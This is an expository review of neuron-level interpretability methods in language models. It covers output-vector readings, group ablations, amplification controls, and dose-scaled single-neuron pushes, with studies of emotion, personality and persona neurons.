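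*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses the J-lens in two ways that would also work for a neuron's output vector w. It ranks tokens by score and reports the highest and lowest, and it approximates a direction as a sum of a few token directions with positive weights. Because the weights must be positive, a researcher studying a gated neuron would run the second analysis separately for w and −w.

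The J-lens averages across contexts, so if later layers used a neuron's output one way in legal documents and another way in love letters, it would produce a blend of the two. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that very noisy values at certain positions can also corrupt the average. Their J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate J for each, and combines these with learned weights that mostly discard the clusters with poor results. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original J-lens.

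### Three objections to neurons

In Part 1 of their study, Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to re-examine three reasons researchers had moved away from studying neurons. They tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off and moving neurons' outputs to other layers.

- *A neuron often fires on several unrelated inputs.* Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add when they fire, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.
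- *The way a model represents a concept can change from one layer to another.* They found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.
- *Facts seem to be spread over many neurons.* They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, which supports the objection. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still read how the model stored it.

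Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama illustrates the first finding. It adds "John" to the output for both a password-cracking tool and a Gospel author, so unrelated inputs lead to the same output. The Transluce description omits this because it covers only when the neuron fires.

Because the neuron adds −w, "John" is at the bottom of the projection list for w, so a researcher who read only the top would miss it.

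The example is less encouraging for social concepts. The password tool and the Gospel author share little besides a name, so only a word connects the neuron's outputs. If a neuron added "partner" in texts about both marriages and law firms, its output would look equally consistent, but it would be evidence for a "partner" token rather than a concept of partnership.

The 1% is a share of cases, not of neurons, and covers only concepts added at the same time. A gated neuron that added apology words when its activation was positive and cooking words when it was negative would never add both at once. Still, the result fits well with Tigges and colleagues' finding that most neurons have one function or one dominant function.

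The second finding and the poor performance of vocabulary projection in early layers can both be true. Neurons in layers 10 and 20 could use the same direction for a concept even if that direction differs from the unembedding vector of any word for it. The finding also covers most layers, not all.

### Grammar, set phrases and apologies

Combining the two readings can separate neurons that look alike from one side. These are invented examples:

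| Neuron fires on | Neuron raises | Likely function |
|---|---|---|
| "my husband", "the king", "her uncle" | "he", "his", "him" | choosing a pronoun |
| "sorry" in any sense | "for", "about", "that" | continuing a phrase |
| "the law firm made her a", "he danced with his" | "partner" | predicting a word |
| "I'm so sorry", "I should never have shouted at you" | "forgive", "forgiven", "okay" | responding to an apology |
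| "my wife", "the man she shares her life with" | "marriage", "anniversary", "together" | romantic partnership |

The first neuron's output suggests that it handles grammar, though it could easily look like a marriage neuron in a corpus with many husbands and few kings. A further test is to replace "my husband" with "my wife". Because w is fixed, the neuron can raise "he" after one and "she" after the other only if its activation changes sign. If it does, the neuron distinguishes men from women and has little to do with marriage.

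The apology neuron is a stronger candidate for a social concept, since the text that activates it and the words it promotes both concern the same exchange between people. Its output alone would not be enough evidence, because "forgive" often follows "sorry" in ordinary text, and a model could learn to link the two words without representing what an apology is. The paraphrase "I should never have shouted at you" is therefore an important test, because it contains no standard word of apology. It would also help to test the neuron on "the bank agreed to", where the next words might be "forgive the loan". If the neuron fires there too, it may only be predicting the word "forgive".

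Sometimes a feature's function becomes clear only from both the text that activates it and the words it makes more likely. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* describes a feature that activates on text about business and competition but makes words about war more likely. Together, these suggest that it helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A researcher who saw only the output might have expected it to activate on text about battles.

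The same work compared the two kinds of description on 2,560 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A language model wrote five sentences that fitted a description and five neutral ones, and the description passed if the neuron's average activation was higher on the first five. Descriptions based on top texts passed for 85.6% of neurons and those based only on vocabulary projection for 71.2%, compared with 50% expected by chance. The words a neuron makes more likely are therefore often a fair guide to the texts that activate it.

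To test output, the researchers amplified a neuron while the model wrote, did the same with two random neurons, and had a judge model pick the texts that matched the description. On this test, descriptions from the projection did better than those from the top texts. Descriptions that combined input and output evidence did well on both the input and output tests. This is a reason to report both kinds of evidence for a supposed social neuron, as Shone and Dunlap did when choosing neurons for the safety experiments in Part 2.

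### From a predicted effect to a real one

A neuron whose projection is unreadable can still affect the model's output. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues examined a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium whose output vector changes the token scores less than that of any other neuron in the model, but whose weights are unusually large. When they raised its activation, the rescaling before the unembedding shrank everything else in the residual stream, and the model became less certain of its next word, though the order of the candidates hardly changed. They also found neurons that make an attention head concentrate on the marker at the start of the text, which in effect turns the head off. If a neuron of this kind affected how a model kept track of who was speaking to whom, the words in its projection might have nothing to do with people.

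A readable projection also does not mean that the model relies on the neuron. In the Wikipedia model, Geva, Schuster and colleagues found that 10% to 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer are active on a typical text. In at least 68% of their examples, the word that the layer's combined output raised most was different from the word that any of its neurons raised most.

A neuron's effect also depends on how close the model's choice is. Suppose a model is choosing only between "he" and "she", and "he" leads by 2 points, with one neuron contributing 0.3 of that lead. Removing the neuron lowers the probability of "he" from 88% to 85%. If the two words were tied with the neuron included, removing it would lower the probability of "he" from 50% to 43%. These calculations ignore later layers, which may partly compensate for the missing contribution.

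Researchers can measure a neuron's effect on the output, rather than predict it, by setting the neuron to a high value on a set of random texts and recording the average change in each token's score. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* tried both this method and vocabulary projection, and describes only this one as causal. The measurement shows what the neuron can do to the output, but not whether the model needs it to handle an apology. Testing that requires removing the neuron's ordinary activation while the model reads an apology and seeing what changes.

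## Evidence from changing groups of neurons

Researchers usually switch off neurons in groups, often chosen by how well each neuron separates two kinds of text, and check whether the model's answers get worse. If switching off a group chosen for apology harms the model's handling of apologies and little else, the model probably uses something in that group for apologies. The groups in the studies below range from 10 neurons to well over 100,000, so the results are much weaker evidence about any one neuron than about the group.

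The approach goes back at least to *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (2020), in which Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The nurse said that" and replaced neurons' activations with those from a prompt about a man. They measured how far this moved the model from "she" towards "he", and traced most of the effect to a small part of the network. *Language-Specific Representation of Emotion-Concept Knowledge Causally Supports Emotion Inference* (2023) took a similar approach to emotion. It describes separate groups of neurons for 14 attributes of emotion concepts. Manipulating these neurons made a model worse at inferring the emotional meaning of new situations.

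### Zero ablation, mean ablation and amplification

Setting a neuron to zero and setting it to its average can have very different effects if the neuron is always active. Take the politeness neuron imagined earlier, with an activation of 2 on blunt requests and 3 on polite ones. If half the requests are polite, its average is 2.5:

| | Blunt request | Polite request |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary activation | 2 | 3 |
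| Change under zero ablation | −2 | −3 |
| Change under mean ablation | +0.5 | −0.5 |

Zero ablation and mean ablation both erase the neuron's difference between polite and blunt requests. But zero ablation also removes a large, nearly constant amount of the neuron's output vector from every text, and later layers may depend on that amount for reasons unrelated to politeness. Mean ablation avoids this, but its result depends on which texts are averaged. If the researcher averaged over only polite requests, the neuron would stay at 3 on polite requests, so the ablation would change nothing there. For a neuron that is close to zero on most text, the two methods are almost the same.

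Most of the experiments below use zero ablation. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) also tried a third method, replacing the whole output vector of an attention block or an MLP in Llama-3.2-1B with a random vector of the same length. In layer 10, disrupting attention harmed the model's emotion labeling significantly more than disrupting the MLP did, so a study that changes only MLP neurons can miss an important part of how a model handles emotion.

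Amplification is the opposite of ablation. The researcher multiplies the activations of a group of neurons, adds to them, or sets them to a high value. Ablation tests whether the model depends on the group, while amplification tests whether the group can push the output in some direction. A group can have this effect even if the model doesn't depend on it. For example, neurons that make "sorry" more likely when set to a high value may hardly be active when the model processes a real apology.

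### Random neurons, other concepts and general ability

Almost any model gets worse if enough of its neurons are switched off, so a drop in accuracy means little without a comparison. The most common comparison is to switch off an equal number of random neurons. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) gives an example from grammar. The researchers switched off 5,228 of a model's 458,752 neurons, chosen for their link to parts of speech, and the next word's part of speech changed in 41.2% of cases. When they instead switched off the same number of random neurons in each layer, it changed in about 3.6% of cases.

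The number of missing neurons can't explain that gap, but general damage still could, since a model that has started to write nonsense will also produce different parts of speech. Researchers therefore also test the model on other concepts.

Zhao and colleagues, who compared ways of ranking emotion neurons in models that process speech, show why this matters. They set 0.5% of the MLP neurons to zero and asked the models to choose a speaker's emotion from a list. These are the changes in accuracy for one of the three models, Audio Flamingo 3, in percentage points:

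| Neurons set to zero | Emotion used to choose them | Other emotions |
|---|---|---|
| random | −0.1 | – |
| most often active for the emotion | −34.6 | −35.3 |
| activity most concentrated on few emotions | −6.5 | −1.9 |
| activity furthest from the neuron's average over all emotions | −15.2 | −2.0 |
| largest lead over the emotion in second place | −14.6 | +0.7 |

Removing the neurons in the second row harmed every emotion equally, even though they look like by far the best emotion neurons when compared only with random neurons. Neurons that are often active during angry speech are mostly active during all speech, and the model needs them for many other things. The last two methods found groups of neurons that mainly affected the chosen emotion. They did so in the other two models as well, where accuracy fell by about 12 to 14 points on the chosen emotion and changed by less than 2 on the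 others.

The table also shows a weakness of random controls. Many random neurons are nearly inactive on a given text, so setting them to zero changes little. A fairer control group would match the chosen neurons in layer and typical activation. Zhao and colleagues report that matching layers made little difference in early checks, but they don't describe matching activations.

The other concepts tested should be close to the one under study. For a group of neurons linked to partnership, testing friendships and business contracts would be more informative than testing chemistry. The researcher should also check general abilities such as arithmetic, factual recall and fluent writing. If removing a group linked to warmth makes the model's replies colder but also causes it to fail at long division, the colder replies may be a side effect of broader damage.

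### Emotion neurons

Results for emotion vary widely between emotions and models. In *Do Large Language Models Have “Emotion Neurons”?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) used invented dialogues labelled with six basic emotions and selected the 1% of neurons whose activity was most concentrated on a few of those emotions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the number of neurons per emotion ranged from 1,070 for surprise to 1,882 for anger. Removing the disgust neurons lowered the model's accuracy in recognising disgust from 96% to 37%. Removing the happiness neurons had almost no effect on its recognition of happiness, and removing the anger neurons slightly improved its recognition of anger.

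In the 70-billion-parameter version of the same model, removing the disgust neurons made almost no difference, while removing the surprise neurons lowered accuracy on surprise from 93% to 74%. These results may be mixed because of how Lee and colleagues chose the neurons. Their measure is similar to the one in the third row of the table above, which didn't reliably find specific groups in speech models either.

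*Do LLMs "Feel"?* reports much more regular effects from far fewer neurons. The researchers gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct short descriptions of everyday events with instructions such as "Always reply in anger". They computed a direction in the residual stream for each emotion and scored every neuron by how much it added along that direction. They then set the highest-scoring neurons in each of the 28 layers to zero. Most of the drop in the model's "emotion score" came from the first two to four neurons per layer, and zeroing up to 128 per layer lowered the score only slightly more. Zeroing random neurons had a negligible effect, averaged over ten draws.

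The emotion score is the residual stream's position along v. Removing a neuron directly lowers this position by a(w·v), the same quantity the researchers used to choose the neuron, so some drop in the score was guaranteed. The random-neuron control can't correct for this because random neurons mostly add little along v. Some of the chosen neurons could also have been responding to the word "anger", because the instructions contained explicit emotion words, although the event descriptions did not.

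A later experiment in the same work partly answers both objections. The researchers removed the instructions and amplified a set of neurons and attention heads. GPT-4o-mini classified 99.65% of the replies as expressing the intended emotion. Since the experiment changed neurons and attention heads together, it doesn't show how much the neurons contributed.

Amplification can also damage what the model is supposed to say. Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models*, asked models to repeat a neutral sentence in an emotional voice. They multiplied the gate values of 0.5% of the neurons by 1 + α. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, with the change in how often two automatic judges heard the intended emotion:

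| Neurons amplified | α | Change in emotion, in percentage points | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 19.0% |
| random | 1 | +0.5 and 0.0 | 22.5% |
| emotion neurons | 1 | +4.3 and +3.6 | 29.7% |
| emotion neurons | 2 | +8.9 and +20.7 | 203.7% |

The word error rate can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors. At the highest setting, the voice was more emotional, but the model had largely stopped repeating the sentence. At the middle setting, 20 human listeners preferred the amplified version in 62% of comparisons and the original in 27%.

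Adding a constant to the gate worked less consistently than multiplying it, possibly because the same addition can push the output in opposite directions on different words. In a gated neuron, adding α to the gate adds α(u·x) to the activation, and u·x can be positive or negative. Multiplying the gate strengthens whatever the neuron was already adding to the output.

Researchers disagree about how much to trust these experiments. In *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary masking gives counterintuitive results that make neurons hard to verify, and propose adaptive masking instead.

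### Personality neurons

Psychologists often describe personality by the Big Five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, negative emotionality (or neuroticism) and openness. Agreeableness is the most clearly social, since it concerns how someone treats other people. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, looked for neurons that respond to each trait in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. To find them, they gave the model the 60 statements of a standard personality questionnaire and asked it to name the trait each statement measures.

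Harada and Hamada took the 30% of neurons that best picked out an intended trait and set them to the high values they reach on statements about that trait, while setting the neurons for the correct trait to low values. The prediction of a probe on the residual stream of layer 16 switched to the intended trait in more than 80% of cases for some traits. The model's answers switched in about 50% of cases at best, and often to a trait that was neither the original nor the intended one. When the intended trait was agreeableness or negative emotionality, the model frequently answered "extraversion".

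The gap between the probe and the answers is larger when counted in neurons, since 30% of one layer, for the probe, is about 4,300 neurons and 30% of the whole model, for the answers, is about 138,000. When Harada and Hamada changed only the neurons in layer 16, the answers almost never switched to the intended trait, even though the same kind of change had easily moved the probe.

The probe result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the probe reads the same layer in which the neurons were changed. Forcing thousands of neurons to the values they have on statements about extraversion makes that layer's output resemble its output for such statements, but later layers may not use the information in the way the probe does. Harada and Hamada also don't compare their groups with random groups of the same size, which would be especially useful when the change covers 30% of the model. Even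 complete success would have shown control only over how the model classifies statements, not over how agreeable its own replies are.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DPN-LE*, studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies when an older method gives it a personality by changing about 20,000 neurons per trait. They found that the method works but can badly damage other abilities. For example, making the model less open lowered its accuracy on school maths problems from 75% to 9%. They conclude that many of the neurons serve both personality and general knowledge.

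Their own method compares 1,000 pairs of replies that are high and low in a trait. It keeps a neuron only if the two averages differ by more than 0.8 standard deviations and the difference is among the largest in absolute size. The first condition alone hardly narrows the search. In layer 12, between 21% (agreeableness) and 40% (openness) of all neurons meet it. With both conditions, about 1,400 neurons per trait remain. The table shows the average change in accuracy over the five traits, in percentage points, with the figure for raising a trait before the one for lowering it:

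| Test | Accuracy before | Older method | DPN-LE |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 75.4% | −16.0 and −40.8 | −10.3 and −5.1 |
| Factual questions (TriviaQA) | 66.4% | −5.1 and −6.5 | −6.2 and −8.2 |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 13.0% | +0.5 and −1.5 | −1.6 and −1.4 |

Changing fewer neurons greatly reduced the damage to maths but slightly increased the damage to factual recall. A variant that gives more weight to the neurons with the clearest differences did less harm to both than the older method. Part of DPN-LE's improvement may come from a milder change in personality, because at the strength Zheng and colleagues used for these tests, its replies scored 8.0 out of 10 for the intended personality, compared with 9.4 for the older method.

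These losses don't prove that single neurons affect both personality and maths. A model that acts impatient or anxious may give short, careless answers to maths problems even if none of the changed neurons takes part in arithmetic. A researcher could test this by giving the model the same personality through its instructions and checking whether its maths gets worse by the same amount.

DPN-LE produces social behaviour that is easy to recognise. When asked about a conflict at work, the model with lowered agreeableness dismisses it as "drama", while the model with raised agreeableness suggests mediation and tries to understand both sides. The method changes hundreds of neurons to get this effect, and the result does not show whether any of them represents warmth or consideration for others.

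### Units for other people's beliefs

Theory of mind is closer to a social concept than most emotions and traits are, but the evidence from ablation is weaker. Jamaa and colleagues found that supposed belief units were no more important than random ones. More surprisingly, removing the units that responded least to hard arithmetic lowered accuracy on a set of maths problems significantly more than removing those that responded most. Removing units that respond little to a concept can therefore impair performance, so they are not a harmless control group.

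Tsvilodub and colleagues used many more stories and ablated theory-of-mind units, up to 1% of all units, in 20 models. As a control, they ablated an equal number of units whose activations differed least between the social and the comparison stories. Accuracy on theory-of-mind questions fell in both cases, but slightly more when they ablated the theory-of-mind units.

The statistical model estimates an effect of 0.25 for removing the theory-of-mind units, only 0.06 more than for removing the control units. If these figures are in log-odds, the usual scale for such models, a language model with 60% accuracy would fall to about 54% without the theory-of-mind units and about 55% without the control units. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.02 to 0.11, so the difference is probably real but small.

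The effect also isn't clearly specific to beliefs. Removing the units harmed pragmatic reasoning (understanding what a speaker means beyond the literal words) about as much. Tsvilodub and colleagues had predicted this, since people need a sense of others' minds for both. But removing the units also harmed entity tracking (following which object is where) by a similar amount. Stories about false beliefs nearly always involve objects that move, so the units may help the model track the objects rather than the characters' minds. This fits the finding described earlier that mostly the same attention heads handle outdated beliefs, outdated photographs and outdated copies of a list.

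Both studies changed entries of the residual stream, not MLP neurons. Setting an entry to zero removes everything the earlier layers added to it, so even a large and specific effect would be weak evidence about the neurons that contributed to that entry.

### Mothers, fathers and other factual relations

The factual relations that Liu and colleagues studied include two kinship relations, mother and father. The groups for these two relations have 3,000 neurons each and share 2,053 of them, while two random groups of that size would share about 11. Much of this overlap may come from the people who appear in both sets of prompts. But the groups for a person's occupation and an athlete's playing position share 297 neurons, even though their prompts have almost no people in common.

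Liu and colleagues removed groups of 10 to 50,000 neurons. Removing 50 neurons lowered the model's accuracy on questions about which constellation a star belongs to from 80% to 50%. The model still answered about 20% of questions about a person's occupation correctly after 50,000 neurons were removed. Removing more than about 3,000 to 10,000 neurons usually started to harm performance on the other relations too.

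One of their tests would be valuable for social concepts. They chose the neurons using only English prompts, then asked the same questions in German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese. Removing the neurons lowered accuracy in nearly all of these languages, which would be unlikely if the neurons responded only to English spellings. The same test could be applied to a group of neurons for partnership, preferably in Chinese or Japanese, since the German word for "partner" is also "Partner".

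### From a group to a single neuron

Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and the right one leads by 3 points. Ten neurons each add 0.5 to that lead. Removing them has these effects:

| Neurons removed | Lead of the right answer | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 95% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 7 | −0.5 | 38% |
| 10 | −2 | 12% |

Suppose the correct answer has a lead of 3 over the wrong one, and ten neurons each add 0.5 to that lead. Removing all ten gives a lead of −2, so the model answers wrongly, but it still answers correctly without any one of them, or any five. If instead one neuron adds 4.1 and the other nine add 0.1 each, removing all ten also gives −2. In this case, removing the one strong neuron is enough to make the answer wrong, and the other nine hardly matter. Removing the whole group therefore can't show whether it contains one important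 neuron, ten equally important ones, or a few that matter among many selected by mistake.

Liu and colleagues found something like the first case. They looked at 103 questions that Llama-2-7B answered correctly with 1,000 neurons off but not with 3,000 off. If the additional 2,000 neurons contained the crucial ones, turning off only those should have made the model fail, but it failed on just 25 of the 103 questions. For most of the others, the model answered correctly with either part of the group off but not with both off.

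Whether a neuron is selected can also depend on small choices, such as who approves the examples. In the experiments on emotional speech, the researchers selected neurons once using examples approved by an automatic judge and once using examples approved by people. The two groups shared only about a fifth of their neurons, though they came from similar layers and had similar effects when amplified. If four fifths of a group can be replaced without much change in its effect, being in the group is poor evidence that a particular neuron carries the emotion.

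A researcher can test how much individual neurons contribute by removing the group in steps, starting with the highest-ranked neurons. A steep early drop in performance suggests that a few neurons matter most, while a gradual drop suggests that many contribute. The researcher can also split the group randomly into halves and remove each separately. The most direct test of a single "partner" neuron is to compare ablating the whole group with ablating every neuron in it except that one. If the damage is the same, the neuron adds nothing that the rest of the group doesn't already supply.

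### When removing one neuron changes nothing

A model may answer just as well without a neuron that it normally uses. In the table above, removing one neuron lowers the probability of the right answer from 95% to 92%, but the answer stays the same. An experiment that only counts correct answers would show no effect. Researchers should record probabilities and include questions for which the model gives the leading answers nearly equal probabilities.

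Other neurons can also make up for the loss. Several neurons may already carry the same information, or later neurons may change their activations in response to the ablation, which researchers call self-repair. For example, one neuron might add 0.5 to the score of "forgive", while a later neuron lowers that score more when the word has a larger lead over other words. Removing the first neuron shrinks the lead, so the later neuron might subtract 0.4 less. The score would then fall by only 0.1, a fifth of the first neuron's ordinary contribution.

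Even changing a whole group of neurons can give a null result, because neurons outside the group may take over. Lee and colleagues warn that, for this reason, their null result for disgust in the larger Llama model does not show that the model has no disgust neurons. The overlap between two groups is also a poor guide to whether one can replace the other. In the smaller model, the anger and disgust groups had an overlap of 48%, but the remaining anger neurons could not replace the disgust neurons.

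Researchers can test for self-repair by holding later neurons at their ordinary activations while they remove the neuron. If removing it has an effect only then, the later neurons were compensating. To test for duplicates, they can remove the neuron together with others that respond to the same texts. Without these tests, researchers could explain away any failed prediction by saying that other neurons compensated. If removing a supposed partnership neuron has no effect by itself, together with similar neurons, or with later neurons held fixed, there is little reason left to think the model uses it for partnership.

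## Evidence from pushing a single neuron during conversation

Researchers can push a neuron instead of switching it off, by adding a constant to its activation at every token while the model reads a message and writes a reply. Because they choose the size of the constant, pushing one neuron can change a whole conversation even if that neuron normally contributes very little. As with amplifying a group, the effect shows how the neuron can change a reply, but it doesn't show that the model normally uses the neuron for that purpose.

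### How the method spread in October 2026

In October 2026, pushing single neurons became popular among people who experiment with open models. Experiments by someone known as Sauers inspired several later projects. Lyra published neuron-explorer, a tool for examining and pushing neurons. A catalogue called Neuronary collected recipes for pushing particular neurons, with names such as "Partner" and "Sleepy".

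Other people soon tried to replicate the recipes. N. Watson published "Persona neurons, pushed hard" on 25 October and "What steering demos measure" on 26 October, the same day M. Bowling published "I audited the viral Qwen neuron zoo". According to Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, the effects in these audits varied with the size of the push, the evaluation setting, and quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. They conclude from the audits that many of the published recipes are fragile or not specific to the effect in their name.

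In *These neurons control territorial claims*, Benson shows how 14 neurons in the open model Qwen3.5-4B change its answers about which country owns a territory. Benson reports choosing the prompts to make each neuron's influence visible. Prompts chosen this way can show that pushing a neuron changes an answer, but not how often it does.

### The size of a push

A push of 5 might be huge for one neuron and negligible for another, because neurons have output vectors of different lengths. Chawla and Dhiman follow Lyra in scaling the push to the model:

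Δa = d × m / ‖w‖

To push a neuron, the experimenter chooses a dose d and adds Δa = d × m / ‖w‖ to the neuron's activation. Here ‖w‖ is the length of the neuron's output vector, and m is the typical length of the residual stream after the neuron's layer, which Chawla and Dhiman measured as a median over the tokens of a reference passage. If m = 20, ‖w‖ = 0.5 and d = 0.3, then Δa = 0.3 × 20 / 0.5 = 12. The activation multiplies the output vector, so the push adds a vector of length 12 × 0.5 = 6, which is 30% of m.

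At the same dose, neurons with other output vectors need very different changes in activation:

| Length of the output vector | Added to the activation | Length of the added vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 24 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |

A dose of 0.3 doesn't make the residual stream 30% longer. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, found that a neuron's output vector is usually almost at right angles to the residual stream, so the push mainly turns the stream towards w. Later layers rescale the stream before they read it, which removes most of the effect of its length and leaves the effect of its direction. By Pythagoras' theorem, the doses in this section have these effects on a residual stream of length 1:

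| Dose | Turn towards the output vector | New length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17° | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 27° | 1.12 |
| 1 | 45° | 1.41 |
| 1.25 | 51° | 1.60 |

If the dose is too high, the model writes repetitive or scrambled text whatever the prompt. Liu found that this happens at a dose of about 1.4 to 1.7 in Qwen and Llama models but at only about 0.3 in Gemma models. A push is therefore useful only if it changes the behaviour at a lower dose. Liu correctly predicted whether a neuron would meet this condition for 11 of 15 new neurons. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right for 10, so for now experimenters have to try a range of doses.

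The same dose can also push a neuron by slightly different amounts in different tools. Chawla and Dhiman used a different reference passage from Lyra's, so their m differs, and a dose of 0.3 in one tool may correspond to 0.25 or 0.35 in the other.

### What a push tests

When a neuron's activation rises by Δa, the residual stream changes by:

Δa × w = d × m × (w / ‖w‖)

The last factor is the output vector scaled to length 1. The neuron's input weights, g and u, don't appear in the formula. Adding this vector directly to the residual stream, without changing the neuron's activation, would produce the same replies. A push therefore tests a direction that the neuron can write, and the result doesn't depend on what, if anything, normally makes the neuron fire.

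A push in effect forces the neuron's gate open on every token, including commas and the instructions at the start of the conversation. It may also be far larger than anything the neuron produces itself. Suppose the activation of the neuron in the example never goes above 4 in ordinary text. At that level, the neuron adds a vector of length 4 × 0.5 = 2, which corresponds to a dose of 0.1. A dose of 0.3 raises its activation by 12, to as much as 16. Later layers never received such a value in training, so it may have effects that the neuron's usual activations never cause.

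*Why Steering Works* (2026) describes this geometrically. A model's activations tend to stay within a limited region of the available space, and a larger push takes them farther outside it, where the rest of the network is more likely to process them badly. The paper assumes this decline in its mathematical model instead of deriving it, but the assumption fits the collapse that Liu measured.

A push can produce fluent text and the intended answer without recreating the state in which the model normally produces that answer. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) reports this for directions found by averaging activations, not for single neurons. The pushes that worked were 77 times as large as the typical natural change in a Qwen model and 26 times as large in a Llama model, and they produced 54% and 82% of the reference effect,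 respectively. Pushes of natural size had almost no effect.

The sign of the push also matters. The "John" neuron that Shone and Dunlap studied normally adds −w, so someone who tested only upward pushes would study the opposite of its normal contribution.

Pushing a neuron is still useful because it shows what later layers do with the neuron's own output vector, which is hard to predict from the weights if the neuron is in an early layer. Shone and Dunlap also found that neurons' output vectors steer a model about as well as directions from trained methods. They had chosen the neurons partly for their likely effects on the output, so the pushes tested an expectation they already had.

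An experimenter can keep a push closer to the neuron's normal role in two ways. One is to look up the neuron's activations in a large body of text and push no further than its highest values. The other is to activate the neuron through its usual input weights, using passages written for that purpose, as in the writing test by Tigges and colleagues. Such passages also activate many other neurons, so the experimenter has to hold the target neuron at its average in a second run to find out what it contributed.

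### 442,368 neurons and one question

The largest collection of pushes is on the website Joshua Fonseca Rivera built for Qwen3-8B. Neuron Persona Library's *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed* covers all 442,368 of the model's neurons. Rivera pushed each neuron up and then down, for a total of 884,736 cases, and asked the model "Who are you?" each time. Without a push, the model answers that it is Qwen, a large language model developed by Alibaba Cloud.

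The doses were much higher than 0.3. Rivera started each case at 1.25, and if the reply was incoherent, tried 1.0, then 0.75, then 0.5, and kept the first coherent reply. The project needed 1,891,603 replies, or about 2.1 per case, which means many of the replies at 1.25 must have been incoherent. A dose of 1.25 is just below the level at which Liu found that Qwen models collapse.

Claude Haiku 5.5, a model from Anthropic, sorted the replies. In 34,220 of them, or 3.9%, Qwen described itself as someone or something other than an AI. For example, it answered, "I am a smallpox virus," when neuron 271 of layer 7 was pushed up. Another 35,074 replies were off topic.

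When the neuron is pushed strongly, about a third of the model's replies change depending on which other prompts the computer processes at the same time, which shouldn't matter. Rivera reran 580 clear personas in three such arrangements, and 536 (92%) reproduced. That rate can't be assumed for all 34,220 personas, which include less clear ones. No person has checked Haiku's labels.

The Library's method doesn't test how often pushing in random directions of the same length produces personas. If random directions also produced one in about 4% of cases, the Library would mostly show how easily a strong disturbance makes Qwen lose its usual identity. If they produced one in only 0.1% of cases, the output vectors of neurons would be unusually effective at producing personas.

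In *Who does Talkie say it is?*, Breen pushed neurons in Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931, starting with ten random neurons in each of its 40 layers. Talkie often describes itself as a person with a profession even without a push, so counting personas doesn't measure the effect of pushing. Breen also warns that strong pushes can cause behaviour outside the neurons' natural range, and that labelling a reply doesn't establish what the neuron does.

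The Library is also poorly suited to finding social concepts, because its only question to the model is "Who are you?" A reply such as "I am a nurse" names a role without showing how the model treats the person it is talking to. A neuron that makes the model trusting or polite could leave the answer almost unchanged and would then count as having no effect. To find such neurons, an experimenter would need to send messages that call for a social response, such as an invitation, an apology or a request for a favour.

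### The "Partner" neuron

Chawla and Dhiman used messages of this kind. They wanted to give a chatbot character a social stance they call a "distant crush", which is guarded, inconsistent and sometimes warm. They had Qwen3.5-4B play Sam, an adult texting a friend, and their instructions did not describe Sam's personality.

They first tried four recipes from Neuronary:

| Name in the catalogue | Neuron | Effect on Sam's replies |
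|---|---|---|
| Partner | 9052 in layer 21 | inserted words such as "partner" |
| Sleepy | 4699 in layer 19 | brought up sleep |
| Second Guesser | 1807 in layer 11 | repeated the prompt or left the role |
| Secret obsession | 5580 in layer 19 | repetitive, incoherent text |

Pushing the Partner neuron is the clearest example so far of producing a social word without the stance that Chawla and Dhiman wanted. The neuron's output vector evidently makes the word "partner" more likely, and comparing that vector with the vocabulary might have shown this without any push.

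But the experiment doesn't rule out a link between the neuron and partnership. Chawla and Dhiman were looking for a guarded crush, which a neuron for partnership wouldn't be expected to produce. They also tested the recipes at only one dose, and their scale differs somewhat from Lyra's. A fairer test would check whether Sam starts to treat the other person as a partner, for example by writing "we should tell our families" or asking what to buy for dinner at home. The experimenter could block the word "partner" and its synonyms, then ask readers which replies sound as if they come from a couple. If the replies looked no different from those produced by pushing random neurons, the push would affect only the word.

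### The search for a guarded neuron

When the catalogue's neurons didn't work, Chawla and Dhiman searched for one themselves. They wrote two replies to each of eight messages, one guarded and one eager. To "Can we meet again soon?", the guarded reply was "Maybe next week. I am busy, but we will see." The eager one was "Yes, please! How about tomorrow? I can not wait." They ran all 16 replies through the model, averaged each neuron's activation over the words of each reply, and computed a score:

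q = (‖w‖ / m) × (average activation on guarded replies − average activation on eager replies)

The factor ‖w‖ / m converts the difference into the same units as the dose. If the neuron with ‖w‖ = 0.5 and m = 20 averaged 1.2 on guarded replies and 0.4 on eager ones, q would be 0.025 × 0.8 = 0.02. Chawla and Dhiman ranked the neurons by the size of q and tested candidates by pushing them.

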